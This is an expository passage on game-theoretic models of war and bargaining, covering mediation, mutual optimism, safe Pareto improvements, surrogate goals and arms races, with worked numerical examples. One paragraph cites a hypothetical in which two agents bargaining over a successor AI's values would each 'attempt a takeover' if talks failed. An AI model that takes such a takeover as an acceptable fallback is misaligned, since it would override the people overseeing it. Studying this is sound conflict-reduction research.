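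As *Crisis Bargaining without Mediation* (Leventoğlu, 2011) explains, the difference is that A's costs affect only A's war payoff, while A's chance of winning affects both sides' payoffs. To judge an offer of 0.2, B therefore needs to know A's chance of winning but not A's costs.

Peace is possible when only costs are private, but the parties may not choose a procedure that achieves it. Leventoğlu studied a state that can dictate the bargaining procedure. If this state doesn't know its opponent's costs, it may make a low offer and risk war, as B does in Powell's model. If it has private information about the odds of winning, it may accept a risk of war to show that it is strong. A party powerful enough to choose the procedure may therefore have little reason to use an impartial arbitrator.

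### Can both sides honestly expect to win?

The parties may also be sincere but wrong. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Before the First World War, British leaders expected to win because of their country's financial power, while German leaders trusted in better technology and strategy. Parties can also overestimate their opponents. Bester and Wärneryd note that NATO considerably overestimated Soviet military strength during the Cold War.

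Fearon points out that Blainey blamed disagreements about relative power largely on irrational moods. Rational parties should find it harder to disagree. John Harsanyi argued that two rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. If their estimates differ, they must have different information, and each should take the other's confidence as evidence. Robert Aumann showed that rational people who start with the same beliefs cannot knowingly "agree to disagree" about the probability of an event.

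Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, illustrate this with a dice game. Two players each roll a die, look at it in private and decide whether to bet that theirs is higher. The bet takes place only if both agree, and each then pays a small fee. A player who ignores the other's reasoning would bet with a 4, 5 or 6. But if the opponent also bets only with those numbers, a 4 can at best tie, so neither player should bet with a 4. The same reasoning then rules out betting with a 5. Two players who bet only with a 6 would always tie and lose the fee, so neither should ever bet.

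Fey and Ramsay concluded that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational parties if war requires both to choose to fight. They extended the result to some parties who process information imperfectly. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, objected that Fey and Ramsay's model lets one side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. In their own model, one side makes an offer without knowing how strong the other is. War happens only when that side is confident that its opponent is weak and the opponent is actually strong, so both are optimistic. B's low offer to A in the earlier example is such a case.

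Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, replied that in models where either side can start a war, mutual optimism is not always necessary or sufficient for war. The two pairs of researchers partly disagree about what counts as an explanation. The main point for an arbitrator is that a party can defect without its opponent's consent, so the reasoning in the dice game offers little protection.

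In a game that Baliga and Sjöström describe, war breaks out if either side attacks. A side's decision therefore matters only if its opponent has chosen peace. That choice suggests the opponent is weak, which makes attacking more attractive. If the sides start with an equal split, each side's private strength changes its chance of winning by up to 0.3, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, then the strongest third of possible types on each side would attack. War would break out 56 percent of the time.

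An arbitrator might hope to cancel out the parties' biases by averaging their opinions. Kryskowski and Kryskowski (2024), in *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty II*, use a formula of this kind for patent disputes. It sets a party's exponent at

½ + ¼ × (P₁₁ + P₁₂ − P₂₁ − P₂₂)

where P₁₂ is the first party's strength as the second party sees it, and so on. If both parties overrate themselves equally, the errors cancel. But if the court relied on what the parties said, a party could rate itself at 1 and its opponent at 0. Against an honest opponent who rated both at one half, it would get an exponent of 0.75 instead of 0.5.

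### What a mediator can do

The arrangement that kept A honest only works if someone can enforce it. When A admits to being weak, B is supposed to accept 0.46, but B now expects 0.5 from war and would do better to attack. To prevent this, A's share after an admission would have to fall to 0.5. A claim of strength would then have to lead to war half the time to discourage lying, and the overall risk of war would rise from 10 to 12.5 percent.

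Baliga and Sjöström describe a solution by Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in which a mediator hears from the parties in private and conceals some of what they reveal. In this example, if A admits it is weak, the mediator could propose an equal split with probability 0.8 and a share of 0.7 for A with probability 0.2. If A claims to be strong, the mediator lets the talks fail with probability 0.4 and otherwise proposes 0.7 for A. When B sees a proposal of 0.7 for A, A is equally likely to be strong or weak, so B expects 0.3 from war and accepts the 0.3 it is offered. If A is weak, it expects 0.54 whether or not it lies. The risk of war is again 10 percent, but no enforcer is needed.

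This mediator does not announce an accurate estimate of power. It sometimes offers A the share a strong party would get, even when it knows A is weak, because if its proposals always matched A's strength, B would know when to attack. The mediator must also be prepared to let talks fail after A claims to be strong. If A expected it to keep trying until it found a deal, a weak A would have no reason to admit its weakness.

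A party has more trouble hiding information when it makes its own proposal, because the other side will ask why it chose that one. *Peace Through Side Payments* (2021) compares bribes offered by one party, requests made by one party and proposals from a neutral mediator. Many different bribes could keep the peace, but none could guarantee it. A request could guarantee peace, but only if it was for one specific amount. Under suitable conditions, a mediator could guarantee peace with a range of proposals.

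When a mediator has its own information about the parties, neutrality can be a disadvantage. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war has a reason to tell B that A is strong even when it isn't, because B would then offer 0.7 and A would accept whether or not it was strong. Knowing this, B should ignore the advice. A mediator who wants B to do well would recommend a large concession only if A was strong, so B can believe that advice. In *Benevolent mediation in the shadow of conflict*, Canidio and Esteban attribute to Kydd (2003) the finding that a party is more likely to believe a mediator biased in its favour. The arbitrator whom B trusts to report A's strength may therefore be one whom A would not accept as impartial.

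Even an impartial mediator may have a reason to favour one side. Canidio and Esteban studied a benevolent mediator who chooses the exponents in a weighted Nash solution to discourage the parties from spending on weapons before the talks. They found that the mediator should favour the party that was stronger to begin with, and should favour it more when the mediator can observe less. The stronger party would therefore prefer an ignorant mediator, while the weaker party would prefer a well-informed one. The exponents in this model do not measure power, because the mediator chooses them to influence the parties' behaviour.

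### Whether better information helps

If private information causes these problems, better information should make peace easier. Bester and Wärneryd found that better information about the opponent's strength does help when extra strength has diminishing returns. A party that knows more about its opponent has less reason to gamble on the opponent being weak.

Information about what each party would gain by prevailing can have the opposite effect. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models a confrontation in which two parties keep escalating until one gives in or a disaster leaves both with nothing. Each party has an imperfect estimate of its own gain from prevailing. When the parties start out alike, more accurate estimates on both sides make a peaceful end more likely. Some parties learn they have more at stake and hold out longer, while others learn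 they have less and give in sooner. The second effect is larger because the confrontation ends as soon as either party gives in.

A small improvement in just one party's information also helps if the parties start out alike, but only half as much. If they start out different, the same kind of improvement can make disaster more likely.

These results concern what each party knows about its own stakes. Sorokin and Winter make no claim about information that also affects the other party's payoff, as information about fighting strength does. Still, the results give a mediator reason to be careful about briefing only one of two unequal parties.

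## Can a bargain follow power without an agreed estimate of it?

Parties that cannot agree on who would win a war may still avoid one. They can negotiate as they otherwise would, with the stronger side pressing its advantage, and change only what happens if the talks fail. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, studied changes that are certain to leave no party worse off, which they call safe Pareto improvements.

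### Bargaining as before, without the war

In one example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which can send the army to demand the desert, or hold back and use the army only for defence. The table lists Aliceland's payoff first.

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
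| Aliceland holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. The parliaments don't know what their commissions will do, so they can't tell whether a particular compromise would be better than leaving the decision to the commissions.

Instead, each parliament can tell its commission to raise no army and to send only the country's leader if it wants to demand the desert. If both leaders demand it, there is no war and each country gets 1. But the parliaments also have the commissions treat this outcome as worth −3, for example by cutting their pay as much as they would after a war. The commissions then face the same choice as before and should decide in the same way, but if both demand the desert, each country gets 1 instead of −3.

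Suppose Aliceland's commission would demand the desert 60 percent of the time and Bobbesia's 20 percent, each deciding independently. The risk of war is then 12 percent, and the expected payoffs are 0.92 for Aliceland and 0.12 for Bobbesia. Under the new instructions, they rise to 1.40 and 0.60. Both countries gain 0.48, so Aliceland keeps its lead of 0.8, and nobody has to estimate how likely either commission is to demand the desert.

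Aliceland keeps its lead only because the commissions act as if it would still be harmful for both to demand the desert. If they valued that outcome at 1, each would do better to demand the desert whatever the other did, and both countries would always get 1. A country that expected to get 2 because its rival would back down would reject that arrangement.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is reasonable for negotiators who are paid according to the table, but less reasonable for a minister who knows that nobody will die. The instructions must also be public and binding, and each parliament's must be conditional on the other giving the same ones, because a country that disarmed alone would get −5 if its rival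 sent an army.

Sometimes one party can make such a change alone, by adopting a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016 and a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann. Suppose Alice can threaten to press a button that destroys Bob's $10,000, and Bob commits to treating a threat to smash a worthless vase just as seriously. If pressing the button would cost Alice $500 and smashing the vase would cost her $450, she does better to threaten the vase. Bob gives in as often as before, so Alice loses no power over him, but when he refuses he loses only the vase.

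### A lottery in place of war

In the desert example, a payoff of 1 is so much better than −3 that the parties don't need a precise forecast of the war. The case of states A and B is harder, because A expects 0.7 from war and will reject any substitute worth less. *Update for readers*, a forum summary of later research on these schemes, suggests a lottery that gives A the whole territory with the same probability that A would win a war. If A has a 0.8 chance of winning and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, the lottery is worth 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B, which is 0.1 more than each would expect from war.

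A might still object. Suppose A could have used the threat of war to make B settle for 0.13, which is more than the 0.1 B expects from fighting. If failed talks lead to the lottery instead of war, B can refuse that deal and expect 0.2. A would keep its bargaining power only if B committed to bargaining as if war were still the alternative.

To set the lottery's odds, the parties also need to know or estimate A's chance of winning. The forum summary assumes that this chance is common knowledge, but in that case the parties could divide the territory 0.8 to 0.2, if it is divisible. If they have to rely on an arbitrator's estimate instead, the margin for error is the same as when the arbitrator divides the prize. A lottery therefore helps with indivisible prizes but does not solve the estimation problem.

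The lottery also needs someone to enforce its result. Even if war would lower B's payoff by 0.3 instead of 0.1, so that B would accept losing the lottery, A would still attack if A lost it. That would raise A's chance of ending up with the territory to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96.

A simulated war could pick a winner without anyone stating the odds. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes parties that bargain as usual but honour the result of a simulation if they fail to agree. But the simulation would need accurate data on each side's troops, weapons and plans, and rules for turning these into a result. A weak party would gain by overstating its forces, just as it would by lying to an arbitrator.

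A real contest on a smaller scale needs no such data. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a precedent but notes that it differs in important ways. One difference is that a duel tests the champions rather than the armies. If A's champion had only an even chance, the duel would be worth 0.5 to A, and A would rather go to war.

In another of DiGiovanni's examples, the substitute is much closer to the original conflict. Two agents negotiate over the values of an AI system that will succeed them. One demands half the influence over those values, while the other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. They can keep these demands but agree that, if talks fail, each will attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. Their actual strength then decides the outcome, so they don't have to estimate it, but they still suffer the damage of a fight.

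### Letting an outsider estimate the risk

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out that parties may misstate what they expect to happen without a deal. For example, in the game of chicken, each driver can claim to be sure the other would swerve. One of their schemes needs a forecast only from someone with no stake in the result.

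Suppose the drivers get 3 each if both swerve and −9 each if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. They agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper instead of driving at each other, and to make payments that reproduce these results. If both write "dare", they take the safe outcome, worth 6 in total, and pay 24 to whoever holds a security they have sold in advance. That leaves each of them with −9, so their incentives are the same as in the real game.

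A buyer who thinks each driver will dare with probability 1/6 values the security at 24 × 1/36, or two thirds. The drivers split the sale price and gain that amount whatever happens. They must not commit before the sale to daring more often, since that would raise the price. The buyer must also have no influence over them.

This means the parties don't have to agree on how they will behave, but they still have to agree on what a war would bring. The drivers know that a crash is worth −9 to each, but two states that wanted to reproduce the payoffs of a war would first have to know those payoffs, which depend on who would win.

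### Promising more in exchange for proof

Another idea, from online discussions of bargaining between AI systems, is for one party to promise to concede more if the other shows it hidden strength. In the earlier case, A has a 0.8 chance of winning because of a secret plan, but only a 0.6 chance if B learns of it. A expects 0.7 from attacking while the plan is secret. If B promises A a share of 0.75 for proof of such a plan, both do better than in a war, because A gets more than 0.7 and B gets 0.25 instead of 0.1.

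The promise must still bind B after B has seen the plan. Once B has seen it, A can expect only 0.5 from war, so B could break the promise and offer little more than that. A would foresee this and keep the plan secret. B could solve the problem by leaving a deposit worth more than a quarter of the prize with a neutral third party, which B would forfeit if it broke the promise.

Proof can also help when B doesn't know whether A is strong. In the earlier example, A had a one in four chance of being strong, and B's best final offer gave B an expected 0.55 with a 25 percent risk of war. If a strong A can prove its strength, B can promise A just over 0.7 with proof and just over 0.3 without it. A weak A can't produce the proof, so B expects almost 0.6 and there is no war. The earlier limits on what any procedure could achieve don't apply here, because they depend on the assumption that nobody can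 check A's claims.

Some kinds of strength are hard to prove, such as morale or an ally's private assurance. If only half of strong parties could prove their strength, B's lower offer to the rest would still lead to war one time in eight. Fey found that new information about relative strength may even raise the risk of war between rational parties, because it changes their demands as well as reducing their uncertainty.

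Participants in those discussions raised further problems. Just by asking for the larger share, A tells B that it has a hidden advantage, which may help B prepare for it. The hidden advantage might be a way of cheating on agreements. If B is a software agent, it may have to show A its code to prove that the promise binds it, which could expose B's own secrets. A neutral inspector could examine both sides and report only whether the evidence met the agreed test, but each side would have to trust the inspector with information that could make it lose a war.

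### When a party would still refuse

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions require the parties to accept a common rule for dividing the gains. DiGiovanni argues that safe Pareto improvements avoid this requirement, because a party that thinks half is fair and one that thinks it deserves 80 percent can keep their demands and still agree to make a clash less destructive. Neither has to give up bargaining power, so a strong party has less reason to refuse than if it had to accept an equal split.

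Very capable agents might need such schemes too. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, another 2026 paper, DiGiovanni considers two AI systems, Alice and Bob, that bargain through programs. Bob could avoid a clash by reading Alice's program before choosing his own. But Alice has a reason to make her program demand more from anyone who reads it first, since a reader is probably willing to adapt. Bob might therefore commit without reading it, and if Alice reasons the same way, their demands may be incompatible.

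The research agenda gives three reasons why a party might refuse a safe Pareto improvement. The other side might join and then demand more, because a clash would now do it less harm. The other side might also stay out and bargain harder against those who join. Or the two sides might insist on different schemes, which would recreate the original bargaining problem.

To deal with the first danger, a party can join only on condition that the other side's demands would be the same whether or not it joined. This may not be enough, because the other side might demand 60 percent in both cases, expecting the scheme to protect it, but would have demanded only 50 percent had it known from the start that the first party would refuse to join. DiGiovanni leaves open whether a scheme must rule this out as well.

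In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) studied parties whose programs can read each other's code. They showed that, under certain assumptions about the parties' beliefs, each party prefers a program that renegotiates after a clash. Each then gets at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome, but that minimum is zero when two parties are dividing a prize.

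This guarantee is valuable if war would be ruinous. If war cost A and B each twice the value of the prize, their war payoffs would be −1.2 and −1.8, and the guarantee would raise both to at least 0. But with costs of 0.1, both already expect more than 0 from war, so the guarantee would not prevent it. The forum summary also reports a flaw in the argument that such an offer would not make a party bargain harder. The proposed fix is to withdraw the offer from any party that does.

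### Who could use these schemes

| Scheme | What must be binding | What someone must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless substitute for a clash | Instructions to the negotiators | That nobody has armed and that demands have not risen |
| Lottery or simulated war | The result, even for the loser | The odds, or the data in the simulation |
| Promise to concede on proof | The promise, after the proof | The evidence of strength |

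States can inspect weapons and hold deposits, but they have trouble making large promises binding. Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, note that scholars of international security doubt that outsiders can enforce agreements between states, although much of the formal theory assumes strong commitment. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a deal in which the United States and China agree to share future resources while neither knows which of them will dominate. The deal would not require an estimate of their eventual power, but it would have to hold after one had pulled ahead. The sketch relies partly on AI tools and third parties to enforce it.

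People and companies are better placed to strike such a bargain because they have courts. Two firms in a patent dispute can agree to replace a trial with a short private hearing. The arbitrator sees much of the same evidence as a judge would, so each firm's odds of winning should be similar, and a court can enforce the result. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) develops safe Pareto improvements from commitments that others can verify afterwards. Such commitments suit contracts better than schemes that require the parties to read each other's intentions in advance.

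Software agents could in principle show each other the code that binds them. However, reading a neural network's code and weights doesn't reliably reveal how it would behave in every negotiation. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists interpretability tools for verifying commitments as a capability that AI systems might develop. If verification is slow, two agents could each lock in a demand for 60 percent before either learns of the other's.

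DiGiovanni also suggests putting strong norms of impartial bargaining in an auditable model specification, a developer's document describing how its AI system should behave. Other parties could then read the norms before negotiating, though they would still need evidence that the system followed them. The norms would also have to define impartiality, since an equal split and the symmetric Nash solution both treat the parties alike but can give different outcomes.

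DiGiovanni's model assumes fully credible commitments and no private information, though DiGiovanni doubts that dropping these assumptions would change which measures against conflict are most promising. That is plausible when the substitute is far better than war for both sides, but less so for a lottery between A and B, which prevents war only if its odds are close to the true odds of each side winning.

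## Does weighting by power reward those who accumulate it?

If a settlement gives more to the stronger side, each state has a reason to arm before they bargain, even when neither expects to fight. Arming uses up resources even when the bargain succeeds, unlike lying about preferences or making a threat that takes nothing to prepare.

### An arms race before a settlement

The model below is an illustration, with assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A buys arms costing *g* and B buys arms costing *h*. If they fight, A's chance of winning is its share of all the arms, g/(g + h). They expect to settle, and the settlement gives A

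(1 − λ)/2 + λ × g/(g + h)

The number λ (lambda) sets how closely the settlement follows power. At 0 the sides split the prize equally, and at 1 each gets a share equal to its chance of winning.

A bit more spending on arms raises A's share at a rate of λh/(g + h)². A keeps buying until this rate falls to 1, the cost of the arms. B does the same, so both buy equal amounts, and the condition becomes λ/(4g) = 1, or

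g = h = λ/4

Each side still gets half of the prize, so arming gives neither an advantage, and each is left with 1/2 − λ/4 after its spending on arms. With full weighting (λ = 1), each side spends a quarter of the prize, so together they spend half of it.

The reward is more lasting for a side that is better at fighting. Suppose one unit of A's arms is worth four of B's. Both sides again spend the same amount, now 0.16 each under full weighting, and A's chance of winning is 0.8. After subtracting spending on arms, A has 0.64 and B has 0.04. A does better than under an equal split, although the two sides together have spent almost a third of the prize on arms.

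### How much weighting does deterrence need?

Setting λ to 0 would remove the incentive to arm for a better settlement, but it would leave both sides defenceless. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a side that bought a few weapons could then take almost 0.8 by force.

More generally, suppose one side secretly arms for an attack while its rival holds the usual λ/4. The attacker chooses *g* to maximise 0.8 × g/(g + λ/4) − g, and the best it can get is

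(√0.8 − √(λ/4))²

A side that keeps to the settlement gets 1/2 − λ/4. At λ = 0.2 this equals what it would get by attacking, 0.45. The attacker would then spend 0.15 on arms, three times as much as its rival, and win three times out of four. A side does better by attacking if λ is below 0.2, while any higher λ leads both sides to buy more arms than they need to keep the peace.

| Value of λ | Arms bought by both sides together | Each side's payoff from settling | Best payoff from arming to attack |
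|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal split) | 0 | 0.5 | almost 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 (symmetric Nash solution) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1 (share equals chance of winning) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The symmetric Nash solution with war as the disagreement point appears at 0.8 because it gives A its war payoff, which is 0.8 times its chance of winning, plus half of the 0.2 that peace saves. An increase in A's chance of winning therefore adds as much to its settlement as to its war payoff, so the sides arm as heavily as they would if war were certain. This rule does well when strength is fixed, but here it leads to four times as many arms as deterrence requires.

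A little weighting can be better than none because it gives each side a reason to arm enough to deter the other. Each side buys 0.05 of arms to increase its share, and those arms make an attack by the other unprofitable.

How much weighting is enough depends on how destructive war is. If war leaves a fraction θ of the prize, and θ is at least a half, the lowest safe value of λ is

1 − 2√(θ(1 − θ))

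This is 0 if war destroys half the prize and 0.4 if it destroys a tenth. Peace therefore requires the most arms when war would do the least damage.

Military spending seems to deter some conflicts. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, found that higher spending reduces conflict between pairs of states, but that even sharp increases bring only modest gains. This is consistent with many states already having more arms than they need for deterrence, though it doesn't show that bargaining led them to buy the excess.

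### The choice of contest function

The results depend on the contest function, the formula that turns arms into chances of winning. Beviá and Corchón (2009), in *Peace agreements without commitment*, use a more general version, in which A's chance is

m × gʳ / (m × gʳ + hʳ)

Here *m* measures A's military skill relative to B's, and *r*, between 0 and 1, measures how much spending matters compared with luck. If the sides are equally skilled, each buys λr/4 of arms in the model above, so halving *r* halves the amount each side buys. One advantage of this formula is that it gives the same odds whether one counts soldiers singly or in thousands.

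Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, uses a formula in which the odds of winning depend on the difference between the two sides' arms instead of the ratio. Any army is certain to beat an unarmed opponent under the ratio formula used above, but the difference formula leaves the unarmed side some chance. An equal split could then be safe without any arms if weapons were expensive enough. So whether deterrence requires any weighting can depend on the choice of formula, which is hard to check against evidence.

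### Which bargaining rules cause the least arming?

The symmetric Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and equal sacrifice create the same incentive to arm when both sides value every unit of a prize equally, because they then divide the prize in the same way. They can differ when extra units bring diminishing returns.

Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, studied two sides that each own some land and dispute another piece. Each can use its workers to farm or to make guns, and the guns determine who would win a war. The sides then divide the disputed land by a rule they know in advance. One rule, split-the-surplus, gives both sides equal gains over their war payoffs. The others are equal sacrifice, which leaves each side equally far short of the most it could get, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

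If the sides are identical, every rule gives each side half the land. But they make the most guns under split-the-surplus, fewer under Kalai-Smorodinsky and the fewest under equal sacrifice, so equal sacrifice leaves both sides best off. Under split-the-surplus, a side that makes another gun raises its own war payoff, which enters the rule directly, while both sides share the loss of output. Under equal sacrifice, the same gun reduces the most its owner could get, and helps its owner only by also reducing the rival's maximum.

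Anbarci and colleagues left the Nash solution out of the proof because it was hard to compare with the others, but in simulations it behaved most like the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They also found that when the sides were very different, no rule might be best for both. They suggest that diplomats often condemn threats because doing so may help maintain a norm of giving war payoffs less influence, which could save resources even if everyone continues to arm.

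All these rules give each side at least its war payoff, so neither side has the incentive to attack that a low λ creates. But that guarantee also limits how much the rules can reduce arming. They can reduce it more when peace brings other benefits. Garfinkel and Syropoulos found that with large enough gains from trade, either equal sacrifice or split-the-surplus can support peace with no arms, while the Nash solution always leads to some arming.

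### When peace talks encourage arming

Institutions that make war less likely can also make it safer to arm. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) studies countries that choose their arms, see each other's and then decide whether to fight, in a model that at first leaves out bargaining. The countries can live in peace without arms if war is very costly, but if it costs very little, they may fight at once to avoid the expense of arming in future.

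Between these extremes, lasting peace is possible only by a fluke. If two countries held equal arms and never fought, either could save money by holding slightly fewer without provoking an attack. But if both cut their arms far enough, one would gain by rearming and attacking. The result is a mixture of lightly armed doves, heavily armed hawks that attack them, and countries with enough arms to deter hawks but too few to gain from attacking doves.

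Jackson and Morelli then added a chance that a dove could buy off a hawk with a binding agreement. As this chance rises, there are fewer wars overall but more hawks, because being a dove is less dangerous and fewer countries choose to be deterrents. War also becomes more likely in the cases where no agreement is possible. Up to a point, the extra arms cost as much as the settlements save, so the countries are no better off on average.

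Data from 1816 to 2000 partly fit this account. Disputes per country became more common, army size relative to population came to vary more between countries, and wars per country became somewhat rarer. But many other things changed over the same period. Negotiated settlements also became less common, which doesn't fit well with an explanation based on easier settlement.

*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) models countries that arm in secret. Suppose war leaves 0.8 of a prize, a strong side beats a weak one three times out of four, and becoming strong costs 0.06 of the prize. Without talks, each side arms with probability 0.4. A weak side gives way to a strong one, so war breaks out only when both are strong, which happens 16 percent of the time.

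| Procedure | Chance that each side arms | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| No talks | 40% | 16% |
| Face-to-face talks that settle a tenth of disputes between strong sides | 44% | 18% |
| Confidential mediation | 36% | 11% |

The risk of having to fight another strong side is the main deterrent to arming. Talks reduce that risk, so more sides arm until it returns to its old level of 40 percent. There are then more wars, because there are more strong sides and each is as likely to fight as before.

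A mediator who conceals part of what each side reports, as in the earlier example, can avoid this. Strong sides get no more on average than they would by fighting, and weak sides do better than they would in open talks. Meirowitz and colleagues proved that no procedure without outside money or information could discourage arming more. The result that open talks cause more war holds only if the cost of arming is neither very high nor very low.

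### Concessions that strengthen the next demand

Land can supply soldiers and taxes, so dividing it according to the current balance of power can change the future balance. Baliga and Sjöström call one form of this problem Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave, but they came back for more.

Suppose A and B share a territory, and B holds 0.1 of it. B's chance of winning a war is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share, and war costs each side 0.1, so B expects 0.44 from war. If strength did not depend on territory, B would accept a share of 0.44. But that share would raise its chance of winning to 0.68 and its expected payoff from war to 0.58, so it would fight for more. B has no reason to fight only once it holds at least two thirds of the territory. A expects 0.36 from fighting immediately, so it will give up at most 0.64. Since no division satisfies both sides,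 A fights while B is still weak.

A can sometimes avoid this war by conceding territory slowly. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, considers states that bargain repeatedly, where each division of territory sets the odds of victory in the next round. If the odds change smoothly with territory, some concession is always small enough to prevent war for one more round.

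Suppose in this example that the whole territory yields 1 a year and both sides value next year's income at nine tenths of this year's, so owning everything for ever is worth 10. War costs each side 1. On the path Baliga and Sjöström calculate for this kind of case, A raises B's share from 0.1 to 0.17 in the first year and 0.24 in the second. The share passes one half in the ninth year and approaches two thirds. Each offer is worth as much to B as fighting with the strength it had before the offer. B must wait a year before using its new strength, either because it can keep a promise to wait that long or because turning land into soldiers takes time.

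Every year, peace on these terms rewards B for its growing strength. How far the process goes depends on how much territory adds to military power. Fearon finds that if territory adds little, the states settle into a rough balance from almost any starting point. If it adds a lot, the state that starts larger gradually absorbs most or all of the other.

Small concessions also fail if power changes in jumps. Suppose B's chance of winning is 0.45 while its share is below 0.3, but rises to 0.8 when its share reaches 0.3 because it gains a mountain pass. B would rather fight than stay below 0.3 forever, and A would rather fight than let B have the pass.

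### Can a transfer make a rival too rich to fight?

Beviá and Corchón reach a more hopeful result with a model in which a transfer gives the poorer country more to lose. Suppose two countries have a combined wealth of 100, of which the poorer country has 10. Each country's chance of winning a war equals its share of total military spending, and the winner takes all the wealth left after the war. If the poorer country spends all 10 on a war, the richer country's best response is to spend about 22. The poorer country then wins 32 percent of the time and expects to end up with about 22 on average, more than the 10 it started with, so it attacks.

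If the rich country first hands over 15, the poor country has 25. In a war, each side would now spend 25, and the poor country would have an even chance of winning the remaining 50. It would expect 25 from fighting, which it already has, so it has no reason to fight, and peace doesn't require a binding treaty. The rich country keeps 75 instead of the 47 or so it could expect from war.

The transfer makes the poor country stronger, as in Ethelred's trap. But in this model, war would use up half of the two countries' wealth once they were evenly matched, so the poor country stops wanting war when it has a quarter of the total, rather than the two thirds it needed in the example of the trap. A transfer brings lasting peace if the recipient's potential losses grow faster than its prospects in war, and if the giver can afford to hand over enough.

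That last condition can fail when inequality is extreme. If the poor country starts with 1, it still needs 25 to be satisfied, which would leave the rich country with 75. The rich country expects 81 from war, so it prefers to fight. Beviá and Corchón also find that transfers fail to prevent war when fighting uses up too few resources. They mention that Alaric accepted gold and silver to lift a siege of Rome but later sacked the city.

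### Promises that a rising power cannot keep

A shift in power can cause a war even if the shift didn't result from either side's arms or concessions. As an example of the commitment problem that Powell described, suppose the territory is again worth 10 and each side would lose 1 by fighting. A would win a war this year with probability 0.7, but B is growing, so A's probability of winning will fall to 0.4 next year.

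A expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 from fighting now. Next year, B could get 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 by fighting, so any peaceful division must then give B at least 5, which is worth 4.5 today. That leaves at most 5.5 for A, even if B gives up all of this year's income. A therefore attacks. B would promise to accept less next year, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. B could not borrow money to pay A now either, because lenders would doubt its promise to repay.

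Weighting by power makes this worse if the weights follow the odds from year to year, because A is then right to fear that its share will shrink. If B's future share were fixed and enforceable, A could wait.

Without an enforcer, B may do better by temporarily keeping the prize small. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, study a rising country that can remove a trade barrier at any time, while a war would make the barrier permanent. In the example, suppose the barrier cuts the income in dispute from 1 to 0.6 a year. Fighting now is then worth 0.7 × 6 − 1 = 3.2 to A. If A waits, B can give it the whole 0.6 this year and remove the barrier next year, when A's war payoff will be 3. Waiting is worth 3.3 to A today, so A prefers peace. Liu and Wen argue that barriers between the United States and China had this effect before China joined the World Trade Organization in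 2001.

Sometimes the rising side attacks first, rather than the declining one. Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014), in *Growth, Import Dependence and War*, point out that Japan attacked the West in 1941 while it was catching up. In their model, dependence on imported strategic goods can lead the rising country to strike first. A forecast of relative strength may therefore leave out a weakness that makes a rising party want to fight sooner.

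### Freezing the weights

If weights depend on power at some past date, later purchases of arms cannot raise them. The suggestion to fix Mutual Worth's default at an earlier date relied on the same idea. Using a past date only works if the parties did not anticipate it. Otherwise they would arm beforehand, and in the illustrative model with full weighting, each would spend a quarter of the prize on arms.

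Once the shares are fixed, arms are useful only for attack and defence. Suppose each side has half of the prize and war leaves 0.8 of it. A side attacks only if its chance of winning exceeds 0.625, so a country that can see its rival's arms needs only 60 percent as many to be safe. It therefore has a reason to cut back to that level, and its rival then has a reason to cut too. As in Jackson and Morelli's model, the cuts continue until a sudden build-up is worthwhile. A small weight on current power avoids this, because the arms that protect a side then also increase its share.

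Frozen weights also fail if power shifts for other reasons. If a new weapon raises A's chance of winning to 0.8, A expects 0.64 from war before any further spending, which is more than its half. Taylor studies a related problem, in which a government offers rebels a share of a country's resources before a random shock changes the rebels' strength. The offer binds neither side afterwards. If the two sides start out equal and war leaves 0.8 of the resources, some division is safe from every possible shock if, and only if, no shock can raise either side's chance of winning above 0.625.

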